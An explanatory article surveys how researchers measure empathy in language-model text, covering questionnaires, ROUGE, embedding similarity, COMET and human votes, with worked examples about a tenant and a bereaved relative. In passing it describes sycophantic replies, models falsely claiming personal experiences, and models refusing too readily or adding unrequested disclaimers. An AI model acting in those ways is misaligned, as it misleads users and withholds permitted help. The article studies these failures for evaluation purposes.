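# Measuring Empathy in the Output of Language Models

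## What does it mean to measure empathy in a text?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, summarise interviews, translate testimony and answer people who write to them in trouble. Researchers mostly check the resulting text for correctness, or for how closely its meaning matches a source. Measuring empathy instead means assessing how far the text adopts a person's perspective while keeping what that person intended, felt and was reacting to. The work draws on psychology and language technology, which do not always define empathy the same way.

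For example, a tenant might write, "I rang him four times about the damp and he laughed at me. My daughter spent Christmas in hospital with her chest. I will never forgive that man."

One model summarises this for a local newspaper: "A tenant says her landlord laughed at her when she rang, four times, about damp. Her daughter spent Christmas in hospital with a chest illness, and she says she will never forgive him." Another model writes: "A tenant contacted her landlord four times about damp and received a dismissive response. Her daughter spent Christmas in hospital with a chest complaint. Relations between tenant and landlord remain strained."

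The second summary says nothing false, but it leaves out the anger and who was angry at whom, since "strained relations" describes both sides equally.

*Semantic adequacy* is how far a text conveys the same content as a source or reference text. The second summary does well on this measure because it includes the calls, the damp, the dismissal and the hospital. The missing anger is arguably content too, so a perfect measure of adequacy would give the summary a lower score, but the scores in actual use may not reflect the loss. *Benchmark accuracy*, the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly, is even further from a measure of empathy in a text because it describes the model. A model could answer every factual question about the damp and still write the second summary.

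Two more terms describe what was missing. *Emotional salience* is how much feeling or importance each part of an account carries for the person concerned. For the tenant, the laugh and the Christmas in hospital probably carry more than the number of calls. *Stance* is the position a speaker takes towards events and people, including whom she holds responsible.

You, Huang and Yu (2026), in *LLMs Should Incorporate Explicit Mechanisms for Human Empathy*, base their definition of empathy on this kind of loss. They treat empathy as an observable property of behaviour: the capacity to model a human perspective and respond to it while preserving its intention, feeling and context. They name four ways in which models fall short: sentiment attenuation, granularity mismatch, conflict avoidance and linguistic distancing. A model can show empathy in this sense whether or not it feels anything.

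### Understanding, sharing and seeming

Psychologists usually divide empathy into two kinds. *Cognitive empathy* is understanding what another person thinks and feels. *Affective empathy*, also called emotional empathy, is sharing that feeling or responding warmly to it. A person can show one without the other. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of how language models handle emotion, points out that someone may recognise distress and offer no support, or react strongly without grasping the situation.

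Papers draw the line between the two differently. *From Encoding to Generation* counts producing a fitting response as affective empathy. Formánek and Sotolář (2024), in *Quantitative Assessment of Intersectional Empathetic Bias and Understanding*, treat the fitting response as a separate quantity that results from empathy and is not a component of it. The psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that empathy "is not hard to define; it's too easy," and that everybody has a definition but nobody agrees.

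*Perceived empathy* is how empathetic a text seems to someone who rates it. *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems* (Concannon and Tomalin, 2023) contrasts it with "inherent" empathy, the capacity someone actually has. The rater may be the person in the conversation (a second-person assessment) or an onlooker (a third-person one). The rating depends on more than the words. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by the psychologist Desmond Ong and colleagues, reports that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language, but give lower ratings when they believe an AI wrote the text.

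The *effect on the recipient* is also distinct, and includes whether the tenant feels heard, sleeps better or rings a solicitor. According to *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, a working paper on the website of Northwestern University's Kellogg School, recipients feel less heard and validated by a reply attributed to AI than by a comparable one attributed to a human. Someone who scores the wording without knowing the attributed source would miss this difference.

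Most of this research scores the text and does not try to measure inner feeling. *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024) describes the "machine behaviour" school, which studies AI systems through what they do, much as others study animals, and avoids attributing inner processes to them. The choice is also practical. Formánek and Sotolář note that affective empathy is hard to measure mainly because it depends on an inner state. Concannon and Tomalin argue that even in people, researchers can estimate inherent empathy only indirectly. They cite a 2015 experiment in which offenders with strong psychopathic traits managed to describe themselves as no less empathic than the control group. Some researchers do look inside models for traces of a user's emotion, but a trace of sadness would show that the model represents sadness, without showing that it feels sad.

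### Rendering a perspective and replying to a person

The word "empathy" is also used for two different tasks. One is to *render* the tenant's perspective for somebody else, as a newspaper summary, a translation or a social worker's case note does. The other is to *reply* to her, as a chatbot does when she writes to it.

Suppose she wrote in despair that there was nothing left for her. A translator should keep that sentence as bleak as she made it, even if the motive for brightening it is kind. A reply has to recognize her despair but need not echo it, and one that agreed there was nothing left would be dangerous. Psychological accounts of empathy allow for this difference in feeling. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* that feeling *for* someone can mean feeling something different from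 what they feel, and they consider matching emotions unnecessary for empathy in general.

Blame needs the same care. "She says she will never forgive him" keeps the tenant's stance without endorsing it, so a rendering can be fully faithful without taking a side. A reply that calls the landlord a criminal on her word alone may please her, but it becomes *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. A reply can also commit what Concannon and Tomalin call a credibility fallacy, where a system claims an experience it cannot have had, such as that chamomile tea helps it sleep. They expect such claims to make a system seem less empathetic.

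A measure designed for one task can therefore give misleading results on the other. For example, a scale that gives warmer text higher scores would give a low score to an exact translation of a cold letter.

### How researchers score a text

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many studies use a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares texts written by models or people. The researcher gives it the text and a set of instructions, and it returns a number or a choice. It can rate thousands of texts in the time a person needs for a few, but its ratings are useful only to the extent that they match those of the people whose opinion matters.

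Raters can give each text a mark, say from 1 to 5, but one rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3. *Pairwise comparison* avoids this by having raters choose the better of two texts. From many such choices, one can compute an *Elo rating*, a score borrowed from chess. On the usual scale, a text rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of their comparisons, and a text rated 400 points above, about 91%. The ratings are relative, so the top text may still be poor.

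*Correlation*, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 through 0, where there is no linear relation, to +1. A high correlation does not mean that the scores are equal. A judge who gives every text exactly one point more than a human does would correlate perfectly with that human but never give the same score.

*Inter-rater agreement* is how closely different raters match when they score the same texts. Two raters who each call 90% of replies "empathetic" at random will agree on about 82% of them, so good measures subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Low agreement can come from careless raters, a vague question, or sincere disagreement about what is kind.

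Agreement among raters does not by itself show that they are measuring empathy. That also requires *convergent validity*, evidence that different measures of the same quality agree, and *discriminant validity*, evidence that a measure does not merely duplicate a measure of some other quality. An empathy score that correlated at .95 with the length of a reply, for example, would mostly be measuring length. The claim that empathy should be measured separately from accuracy and semantic adequacy is a claim about discriminant validity.

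### Why not ask the model?

Giving a model a questionnaire would be much simpler. Psychologists have many, and the *Toronto Empathy Questionnaire* is typical. To develop it, Spreng, McKinnon and colleagues (2009) gave 142 questions to 200 undergraduates and kept 16 that loaded on a single factor, which they describe as primarily emotional. In people, scores correlated with other measures as expected, at .74 with an existing scale of empathic concern, .35 with a scale of perspective taking, and −.30 with a questionnaire on autistic traits.

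The first problem is the wording of the items, which Psychology Tools' *Toronto Empathy Questionnaire (TEQ)* prints in full. Respondents report how often they become irritated when someone cries, whether they change the subject when a friend starts talking about his problems, and whether they can tell that others are sad when nobody has said so. A chatbot has no friends, and a text-only system can't observe people who say nothing, so it is unclear what a truthful answer would be.

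For a respondent with no emotional life, "never" is perhaps the most defensible answer to each item on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire (TEQ). Answers are scored from 0 for "never" to 4 for "always", according to EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures at the University of California, San Diego. The scoring key published by OUSHI reverses the scale for eight of the sixteen items, and the total ranges from 0 to 64. A respondent who answers "never" to every item would therefore score 32, half the maximum.

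In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave standard psychological tests to eleven models between June and November 2024 and compared the scores with published human results.

| Test | What it asks for | Best model result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories | explaining white lies, double bluffs and the like | 4.00 on every story type (three models) | children aged 5 to 12, at most 3.64 on any type |
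| Situational Test of Emotional Understanding | choosing the emotion a situation would cause | 0.80 (GPT-4o) | psychology students, 0.71 |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire | self-reported feeling | 14 (GPT-4o) | psychology students, about 44.5 |

Williams and Rosman conclude that large models beat people on cognitive empathy and fall well short on affective empathy. The evidence partly supports the claim about cognitive empathy. GPT-4o outscored psychology students on emotional understanding, but Gemini 1.5 Pro only equalled them, and outscoring schoolchildren on the Strange Stories is a modest achievement. On a test of recognising emotions from pictures of eyes, GPT-4o's lead over a group of master's students was not statistically significant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below them.

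The second half is much less well supported. Five of the eleven models scored exactly 0 on the Toronto questionnaire. Under the published key, a model scores 0 only if it answers "always" to being irritated by tears and to seven similar items, and "never" to every kindly one. It is hard to believe that five models described themselves this way. Perhaps they declined to answer and the refusals were counted as 0, or perhaps nobody reverse-scored the negative items; the article describes the total as the sum of the responses. Either way, the score is little evidence of how warm the models' writing is. Williams and Rosman concede that self-report scales are doubtful proxies for shared feeling. Even so, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites the contrast in support of a "tentative picture" of models as stronger on cognitive than on affective empathy.

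Questions worded for humans may suit models poorly, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that models actually do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers were very consistent, but the average correlation with people's ratings of the same models' behaviour was only .09. Human raters' and model judges' ratings correlated with each other at .51. On responsiveness, the trait nearest to general helpfulness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with model judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's. With 25 models that difference is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to check a questionnaire with a model judge alone. Contreras did not test empathy itself.

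Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, come closer to measuring empathy in a text. They took statements about empathy and three other traits from established questionnaires, including the Toronto questionnaire, and turned them into dilemmas on which a user asks for advice. A statement about putting oneself in another's shoes when upset became a tendency to *recommend* doing so, so the model doesn't need to be upset. Ten people then chose the better action in each of about 2,300 scenarios. The models' self-reports predicted their advice poorly. People also did not always prefer the response that showed more feeling. In one scenario, a manager who was as frightened of layoffs as the team asked whether to admit it. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting the fear, but 90% of the human respondents preferred composure.

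Self-report is informative in some settings. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) finds that with a fine-grained instrument, and within a single session, models' statements match their behaviour about as well as people's intentions match theirs. For sycophancy, the link disappeared when the questions and the behaviour came from separate sessions. Since an evaluator would want to rule out sycophancy in a warm reply, a questionnaire is a poor substitute for reading the replies.

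### The criticism of vague definitions

Scoring a model's text instead of its self-description still requires deciding what to look for, and language-technology researchers were slow to do so. Lahnala and colleagues classified 48 papers on empathy from their field and found that 28 did not clearly define it. Eight gave no definition, ten left readers to infer one from the task, and ten offered a description too vague to separate empathy from related ideas such as sympathy. The evaluations were no better. Nineteen papers used a single label or rating that covered only emotional empathy, and just eight used several items covering both emotional and cognitive empathy.

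Lahnala and colleagues argue that, in practice, researchers often substituted emotion recognition for empathy. A system that detected the user's emotion and answered in a matching tone counted as empathetic. Such a system could correctly label the tenant's message "anger" and still miss that the laugh was the worst part. They point to an approach from psychology that, to their knowledge, their field had never tried. Researchers ask the person what she was thinking and feeling, then compare her answer with an observer's inference. The match is called *empathic accuracy*, and Lahnala and colleagues regard it as better evidence than a third party's guess.

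Other proxies were cruder. Concannon and Tomalin write that the developers of XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot billed as empathetic, measured its empathy by the number of active users and the number of turns in a conversation. They object that people can also play a computer game all day, and nobody thinks the game is empathetic. Crude measures are still common. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a systematic review, found that studies comparing the two mostly measured empathy with a single rating item, and that the raters included medical students and stand-ins for patients.

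In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a careful definition of empathy makes a practical difference, using 18 prediction tasks from nine datasets. They trained a small language model on one task, then on another, and checked whether the first had helped with the second. How detailed the definition of empathy was and how directly the labels corresponded to it predicted the outcome better than the size of the dataset or the similarity of the texts. Two of the researchers rated those properties themselves, so the ratings are partly subjective. Labels can also lose the detail of a good definition. One dataset of condolence messages started from six dimensions along which an observer might see a sufferer's situation, but its annotators were asked only for a single empathy score.

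## Why do accuracy and similarity scores miss feeling and stance?

Researchers built the standard scores for other tasks, such as marking exams, comparing summaries and ranking translation systems. Each score reduces its inputs to a single number, which can discard information about feeling and stance.

Suppose a bereaved relative says of a care home, "They ignored my calls for three days and my mother died alone." Two models restate the complaint:

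- Text A: "Calls went unanswered for three days and the mother died."
- Text B: "Nobody picked up, day after day, while Mum was dying by herself."

Text A leaves out who ignored the calls, whose mother she was and that she died alone. This is linguistic distancing, impersonal wording that removes the people who acted or felt. Text B also has faults, because it omits the three days and softens "they ignored my calls" to "nobody picked up". But it keeps the loneliness, and the speaker is still a grieving child. Most readers would probably find B closer to what the relative meant to convey.

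### Multiple-choice accuracy

Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark depends only on which options a model picks, not on what it writes, even when the questions are about emotion. An exam might present the relative's complaint and ask whether the speaker is angry, grateful, indifferent or amused. A model can correctly pick "angry" and still write Text A. Choosing anger from a list of four is easier than noticing, unprompted, that the anger belongs in the summary. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, repeats an earlier criticism that many empathy tests depend on multiple choice or explicit cues, which makes them unlike real conversations.

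### Counting shared words

Scores based on word overlap do at least look at the text. The best known for summaries is ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, which Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced as a way of comparing a computer's summary with summaries that people wrote. The measures in *ROUGE* count overlapping units, which may be single words, longer sequences or pairs of words. ROUGE-1 uses single words:

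- precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's text
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line simplifies to twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The reference here is the relative's own 12-word sentence. The table adds Text C, "I ignored their calls for three days and my mother died alone," which reverses the blame.

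| Text | Words | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (impersonal) | 10 | 7 | 14/22 = 0.64 |
| B (faithful paraphrase) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C (blame reversed) | 12 | 10 | 20/24 = 0.83 |

Text A shares "calls", "for", "three", "days", "and", "mother", and "died". Text B shares no words, since "day" is not "days" and "Mum" is not "mother". Some versions of ROUGE apply stemming, which reduces words to a common root, but that would match at most two of B's words and raise its score to about 0.17. Text C gets the highest score of the three, although it accuses the wrong person.

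Counting longer units doesn't help. ROUGE-2, which uses pairs of neighbouring words, scores A at 0.40, B at 0 and C at 0.73. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, gives the same scores as ROUGE-1.

Text B's zero shows a failure to recognise synonyms more than a failure to recognise feeling, because any thorough paraphrase, even a cold one, would also get a zero. It is also partly bad luck, since a second human reference might have contained "Mum" or "by herself". Text C is a more serious problem. Swapping "they" for "I" and "my" for "their" lowers the score by only two words out of twelve, the same as swapping any other two words, and extra references wouldn't change that much.

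Popović's chrF (2015), a score for translations, applies the same kind of F-score to short runs of characters. "Day" matches most of "days", so Text B gets a little credit. But the pronouns that show who is blamed are only a few characters in a sentence of about fifty, so they have little effect on the score.

Choosing a reference is also harder for replies than for summaries. A summary has a source to be faithful to, but there are many good ways to answer a grieving person, and a good reply may share hardly any words with the one a researcher picked. In *Embedding Analogies for Evaluating Emotion in LLM-Generated Utterances*, Jafari, Lefever and Hoste reject ROUGE and BLEU, a similar score from translation, because they consider overlap with reference texts to be high whether or not the emotion comes across. In *ER-EDF*, a study of spoken dialogue, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found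 low overlap instead. Average ROUGE-1 scores against one set of reference replies ran from 0.14 to 0.23, even for systems whose replies human raters mostly preferred. In both cases, the size of the score indicates little about empathy.

### Comparing embeddings

The obvious remedy for the synonym problem is to compare meanings instead of words. An encoder, a neural network trained for this purpose, converts a text into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Texts with related meanings should get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* then measures the angle between two lists, a and b:

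cosine(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out the length of each list, so only direction affects the result, which can range from −1 to +1. *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) points out that in practice sentence embeddings often bunch together in a narrow range, so a cosine of 0.8 does not mean that two texts are 80% the same.

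BERTScore applies the same idea word by word. It gives each word (or piece of a word) an embedding that depends on its context, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the cosines into a precision, a recall and an F1. "Mum" would pair with "mother" and "dying" with "died", so Text B would no longer get zero. But the basic version gives every word equal weight. Text A has no good match for "alone", which lowers its score by part of one match in twelve. Losing "three" would lower it about as much, even though "alone" matters more to the relative.

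What counts as "similar" depends on how researchers train and test the encoder. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a common scale on which two texts score 0.2 if they share a topic and 0.8 if they are mostly equivalent and differ only in unimportant details. The paper criticizes the scale for relying mainly on topic and leaving out negation. The word "unimportant" is an equal problem here, because a rater who considers "alone" an unimportant detail would give Text A 0.8.

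Training also pushes encoders to match texts by subject. They learn from pairs that share one, such as a title and its article or a question and its answer. "I love pineapple on pizza" and "I hate pineapple on pizza" share a subject too, and Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) use them as the title example of a paper on encoders that give opposing views high similarity. Negating a sentence can even raise its similarity to another. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants, identical except for the words "very well", had a cosine of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one was negated.

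*Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) tested eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026 on thousands of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. For each encoder, it compared the average cosine similarity of sentence pairs with the same sentiment to that of pairs with opposite sentiments. The two averages differed by only 0.003 to 0.064, and newer and larger encoders did no better.

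The embeddings did contain the sentiment, since a simple classifier trained on them could tell positive from negative with up to 91.3% accuracy. But cosine similarity adds up contributions from every direction in the embedding, and the direction that separates positive from negative held only 2.4% to 6.7% of the variation in the four encoders for which Moghadasi gives the figure. The other directions therefore outweighed sentiment in the similarity score.

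Topic does not seem to crowd out feeling completely. In three encoders that Moghadasi tested on other qualities, cosine separated news topics by only 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.009 to 0.017 for six emotions and 0.014 to 0.054 for stance on climate change. All of these gaps are small, though the gaps for emotion are smaller than those for topic. Small gaps can still be enough to rank texts usefully. When Moghadasi ranked sentences by cosine, those with matching sentiment came out ahead somewhat more often than chance, and clearly more often for some encoders.

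Text A lost *intensity*, and film reviews that are either positive or negative don't test for that. Jafari and colleagues come closer. They had GPT-4.1 strip the emotion out of transcripts from 965 short YouTube clips, mostly people reviewing books and films, while changing as little else as possible. The average cosine between the original and the stripped version was 0.93. When GPT-4.1 put the emotion back in, the average cosine with the original was 0.91. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first set of texts had a label attached naming the emotion, and some clips were neutral to begin with. Still, anyone using a cosine of 0.9 as a pass mark would have passed both versions.

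For stance, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, built a test much like the comparison between Texts B and C. They took opinions from online consultations on subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion twice, once keeping the stance but changing the words, and once keeping most of the words but reversing the stance. A measure that tracks stance should place the first version closer to the original. They made 875 of these sets, and also tested the encoders on real statements, checking whether the statements a participant rated higher were closer to what that participant had written.

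| Encoder | Correct on real statements | Correct on rewritten sets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

On the rewritten sets, three of the four encoders mostly picked the statement that the original writer would have rejected. This is worse than guessing, which would be right half the time.

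The middle column shows how the problem can go unnoticed. People who agree tend to use similar words, so cosine similarity does better than chance on real statements, and a researcher who checked it only on such data might think it measured agreement. A model that rewrites testimony in neutral language breaks that link between wording and stance.

There are two reasons to interpret the 6% cautiously. Blair and colleagues designed the rewritten sets to be hard for cosine, and a reversed stance is a bigger change than the missing stance in Text A. Training an encoder on similar sets also improved its results considerably, so the weakness is at least partly fixable.

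Reversing an accusation also clearly changes its content, so these experiments most directly show that common similarity scores measure semantic adequacy poorly. This is a practical reason to measure stance and feeling separately, but it doesn't show whether an empathy score would add anything to a much better adequacy score.

### Scores trained on human ratings

COMET, a widely used score for translations, learns from human ratings. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that COMET takes in the source text, the machine's translation and a human reference translation. An encoder turns all three into embeddings, and a small network predicts a quality score from them. Training minimizes the squared difference between the network's predictions and the scores that human raters gave.

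In principle, training on human ratings could solve the problem. Moghadasi's classifier shows that a trained network can detect sentiment from an embedding even where cosine similarity can't, so if raters had consistently marked down translations that lost the speaker's anger, COMET could have learned to do the same. But the raters were judging overall translation quality, and it is hard to know how much weight they gave to anger or what the network learned from their ratings. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) notes that COMET has agreed well with human evaluation, but also that researchers describe such scores as black boxes and that COMET's output depends heavily on the encoder it starts from.

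Metrics that agree with human ratings on ordinary text may not do so when the intended meaning is far from the literal words. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts full of slang and wordplay, and had people rate them from 0 to 3. The correlation with the human ratings was .21 for CometKiwi (a version of COMET that needs no reference translation), .06 for XCOMET (a newer related metric), and −.12 for BERTScore.

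XCOMET gave translations with severe errors a higher average score (0.74) than translations without errors (0.57). Qiu and colleagues blame literal translation. In one post, a shopper asks how much something cost, using a slang word for money that normally means "metre". XCOMET gave the literal translation, "how many meters of this did you buy?", a score of 0.88.

This experiment tested cultural meaning on unusually difficult posts, so its numbers don't apply to a plainly worded complaint. But the same kind of error may occur there, with a fluent sentence staying close to the source's wording and missing what the writer was doing with it. Researchers who care about emotion in translation tend not to rely on COMET to measure it. For instance, *Beyond Semantics* (Wiśniewski and Czudy, 2026) reports COMET as a check on general quality and measures the loss of emotion separately.

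### Votes for the better answer

General preference rankings don't use reference answers. On Arena, a public website, visitors type in a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into Elo-style ratings. One advantage for measuring empathy is that the voter is usually the person the reply addresses, rather than an onlooker guessing at that person's reaction.

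A vote doesn't record why the voter preferred a reply. Suppose the bereaved relative asks how to complain about the care home. One reply gives the full complaints procedure in numbered steps, and the other gives two sentences of real sympathy and the name of the regulator. A vote for the first might have something to do with empathy, if the relative found brisk competence more comforting than condolences, but it might also mean only that the reply was more useful, longer or better organised.

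Averaging over many votes doesn't separate the reasons behind them. Suppose a fifth of all requests come from people in distress. One model wins 80% of its comparisons on those requests and 45% on the rest, while another wins 20% and 60%. Both win 52% overall, so against the same opponents they would get the same rating, although the first is far better with people in distress. An overall ranking could still resemble an empathy ranking if the same models were good at everything, but that would have to be checked against data.

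Asking voters specifically about empathy helps, but their votes can still reflect other qualities. *HEART* asked human raters to choose the message that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way, so their choices combined judgements of naturalness and empathy. When the researchers analysed the raters' reasons, they first adjusted statistically for the length, wordiness and position of the replies, because any of these can sway a choice between two texts.

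### Can a similarity score be made sensitive to emotion?

A defender of similarity scores could accept most of this but argue that researchers are comparing the wrong things. If cosine similarity over a general-purpose embedding mostly reflects topic, researchers can use an embedding that reflects emotion.

Jin and colleagues made two variants of BERTScore to evaluate a spoken dialogue system that identifies a speaker's emotion, picks a strategy such as calming or validating, and then replies. Emo-BERT compares only the words that appear in a dictionary of empathy and distress terms. Emp-BERT compares all the words but takes its embeddings from a model trained to recognise emotion in conversation. When human raters chose the more empathetic of two replies, Emo-BERT picked the same reply 75.5% of the time and Emp-BERT 75.0%.

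The 75% is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was lopsided. Each pair set a reply from the new system against one from the same model with an ordinary prompt, and raters preferred the new system about 80% of the time. If the 75% comes from those same judgements, as it appears to, always choosing the new system would have done at least as well. The correlations are more informative, and they are weak. The size of Emo-BERT's preference correlated with the human choice at .25, and Emp-BERT's at .11, which was not statistically significant.

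Jin and colleagues also don't report how often plain BERTScore agreed with the raters, so we can't tell whether the emotional variants improved on it. Even BLEU and ROUGE scores were mostly higher for the new system on average. The variants still need a reference reply, which in this study came from another language model tuned to sound supportive, so a high score means that a reply resembles what that model would write.

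Renderings don't have this last problem, because the person's own words can serve as the reference. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) compares source and translation directly, using one embedding model trained on four emotions (joy, sadness, anger and fear) and another trained on five grades of sentiment from very negative to very positive. It presents this as a cheap but limited alternative to a model judge. The categories are coarse for a case like the relative's, since Text A might well still be classified as sad and negative, and loneliness is not one of the four emotions. Recognising emotion in natural speech is also difficult. On the YouTube transcripts, the best classifier that Jafari and colleagues tried reached an F1 of only 36%, compared with about 60% on a standard set of acted dialogue.

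Cosine similarity and BERTScore can in principle reflect emotion, and they are cheap, fast and repeatable. Moghadasi trained a small add-on that reshapes existing embeddings around sentiment, which widened the gap between same-sentiment and opposite-sentiment pairs at least sevenfold. However, results on a standard test of general similarity fell by 38 to 41 points, from above 80. Joining the old and new embeddings reduced the loss to between 2 and 12 points. Tuning a score for feeling can thus make it worse at measuring general similarity, which is a reason to report a separate score for each.

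Stance is harder to recover this way. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes it from sentiment, since a text can be full of negative expressions and still support its target. According to the paper, a writer's stance usually lies in how the argument fits together, which is hard to capture with methods that treat a text as a bag of separate words. Emo-BERT's filter could make this worse. If the dictionary kept "ignored", "mother", "died" and "alone" from the relative's sentence, Text C would contain all four and get a nearly perfect score, because the filter would drop "they", "I", "my" and "their" as unemotional.

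## How can the distortion of a person's perspective be measured?

Researchers can list the ways in which a text distorts what a person meant and measure each one, instead of repairing a similarity score. You et al. take this approach in a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper mainly argues that the field should change how it builds and tests models.

You et al. define empathy by whether a text preserves a person's intention, feeling and context, so a model can break no rule and still fail to show empathy. They argue that even well-aligned models that comply with their developers' policies often tone down the person's feelings, misrepresent what matters in the situation and take too rigid a stance towards the people involved.

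The tenant's complaint about her landlord can illustrate their four failures.

| Failure | What the tenant said | What a model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment attenuation | "I will never forgive that man." | "She is disappointed with her landlord." |
| Granularity mismatch | "My daughter spent Christmas in hospital with her chest." | "The family has had some health issues." |
| Conflict avoidance | "He laughed at me." | "The two found it hard to communicate." |
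| Linguistic distancing | "I rang him four times about the damp." | "Repeated contact was made regarding damp." |

The failures overlap, so a researcher who adds up four separate scores could count the same fault several times. For example, "The two found it hard to communicate" smooths over a conflict and is also milder and vaguer than what she said.

You and colleagues also organise the failures along three dimensions, cognitive, cultural and relational empathy, to explain how they appear in different tasks. In the tenant's case, a model that missed why the laugh hurt would have a cognitive problem. A translation that turned her bluntness into official politeness might have a cultural one, and a chatbot that answered her like a complaints department would have a relational one. Affective empathy, which psychologists usually pair with cognitive empathy, is not among the three, but the definition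 includes feeling as something the text has to preserve.

### Sentiment attenuation

To measure a loss of intensity, a researcher needs one score for the person's words and another for the model's text. If raters give "I will never forgive that man" 9 out of 10 and the summary "She is disappointed with her landlord" 3, the summary has lost 6 points. A model that weakened half its texts by 3 points and exaggerated the other half by 3 would have an average error of zero, so it is better to report weakening and exaggeration separately.

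Rating by hand is slow, so researchers often use a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive, neutral or negative. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, ran classifiers on Reddit posts and news articles and on models' summaries of them, then compared the probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives the tenant's account a 90% chance of being negative, 8% neutral and 2% positive, and gives a summary 40%, 55% and 5%. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) reduces the difference between the two lists to one number. If P is the list for the source, Q the list for the summary and M the average of the two, then:

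JSD = ½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each label, it divides the first list's probability by the second's, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by the first list's probability. It then adds up these values for all the labels. With logarithms to base 2, JSD ranges from 0 when the lists are identical to 1 when no label has a positive probability in both. The JSD in the example is about 0.22.

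The weakness is that a classifier's probability measures confidence in a label rather than intensity. "I'm a bit annoyed with my landlord" and "I will never forgive that man" are both plainly negative, so a classifier might give each a 97% probability of being negative. The JSD between them would then be close to zero.

Krasitskii and colleagues also used *sentiment variance*, the spread of sentiment scores across a set of summaries. If all the summaries drift towards neutral, the spread shrinks. But because variance describes the set as a whole, it can miss errors even when every summary is wrong. If half the people in a collection were furious and half were delighted, a model that swapped their feelings would leave the variance about the same.

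### Granularity mismatch

The right amount of detail depends on who is reading and why, so granularity has no fixed target. A 30-word news item has to drop details that a social worker's file should keep.

For a rendering, one could list the details in the account, ask the person how much each matters, and check which of them survive. Suppose the tenant gives these weights:

| Detail | Weight |
|---|---|
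| Four calls | 1 |
| Damp | 2 |
| He laughed | 5 |
| Daughter in hospital | 5 |
| At Christmas | 3 |
| Will never forgive him | 4 |

A summary that keeps the calls, the damp and the hospital gets 8 of the 20 points, while one that keeps the laugh, the hospital and the refusal to forgive gets 14, although each contains half the details. The weights reflect how much each detail matters to her emotionally, which a count of facts would miss. They would be expensive to collect, and if a model judge guessed them, an onlooker would again be deciding what matters to her.

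This method only catches missing detail, but a reply is more likely to have too much. If the tenant asks what to do about her daughter's cough tonight, nine paragraphs on housing law won't help her, however accurate they are. A judge could rate the amount of detail from −2 (far too little) to +2 (far too much), but the researcher should average the ratings' distances from zero. Otherwise, a model that gave far too little detail half the time and far too much the other half would appear perfect.

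### Conflict avoidance

A test of conflict avoidance has to start from an account that contains a real conflict. A rater or model judge then checks whether the generated text still states the grievance and whom it is against. The simplest score is the share of texts that fail this check. For example, if a tenant blames one person for a dispute, "The two found it hard to communicate" fails because it splits the fault between two people.

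For replies, the result depends heavily on the judge's instructions. For example, this reply acknowledges the grievance without saying whether the landlord broke the law: "He laughed at you while your daughter was ill. No wonder you're angry." It passes if the judge is asked whether a reply *acknowledges* the conflict, but it may fail, along with many good counselling replies, if the judge is asked whether a reply *confronts* the conflict.

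Such a strict test could give every model the maximum score for avoidance. The researcher then couldn't rank the models or tell whether they were all bad or the test was impossible to pass. One easy check is to score some replies from experienced counsellors and some deliberately blunt ones. If those also get the maximum, the test is too strict.

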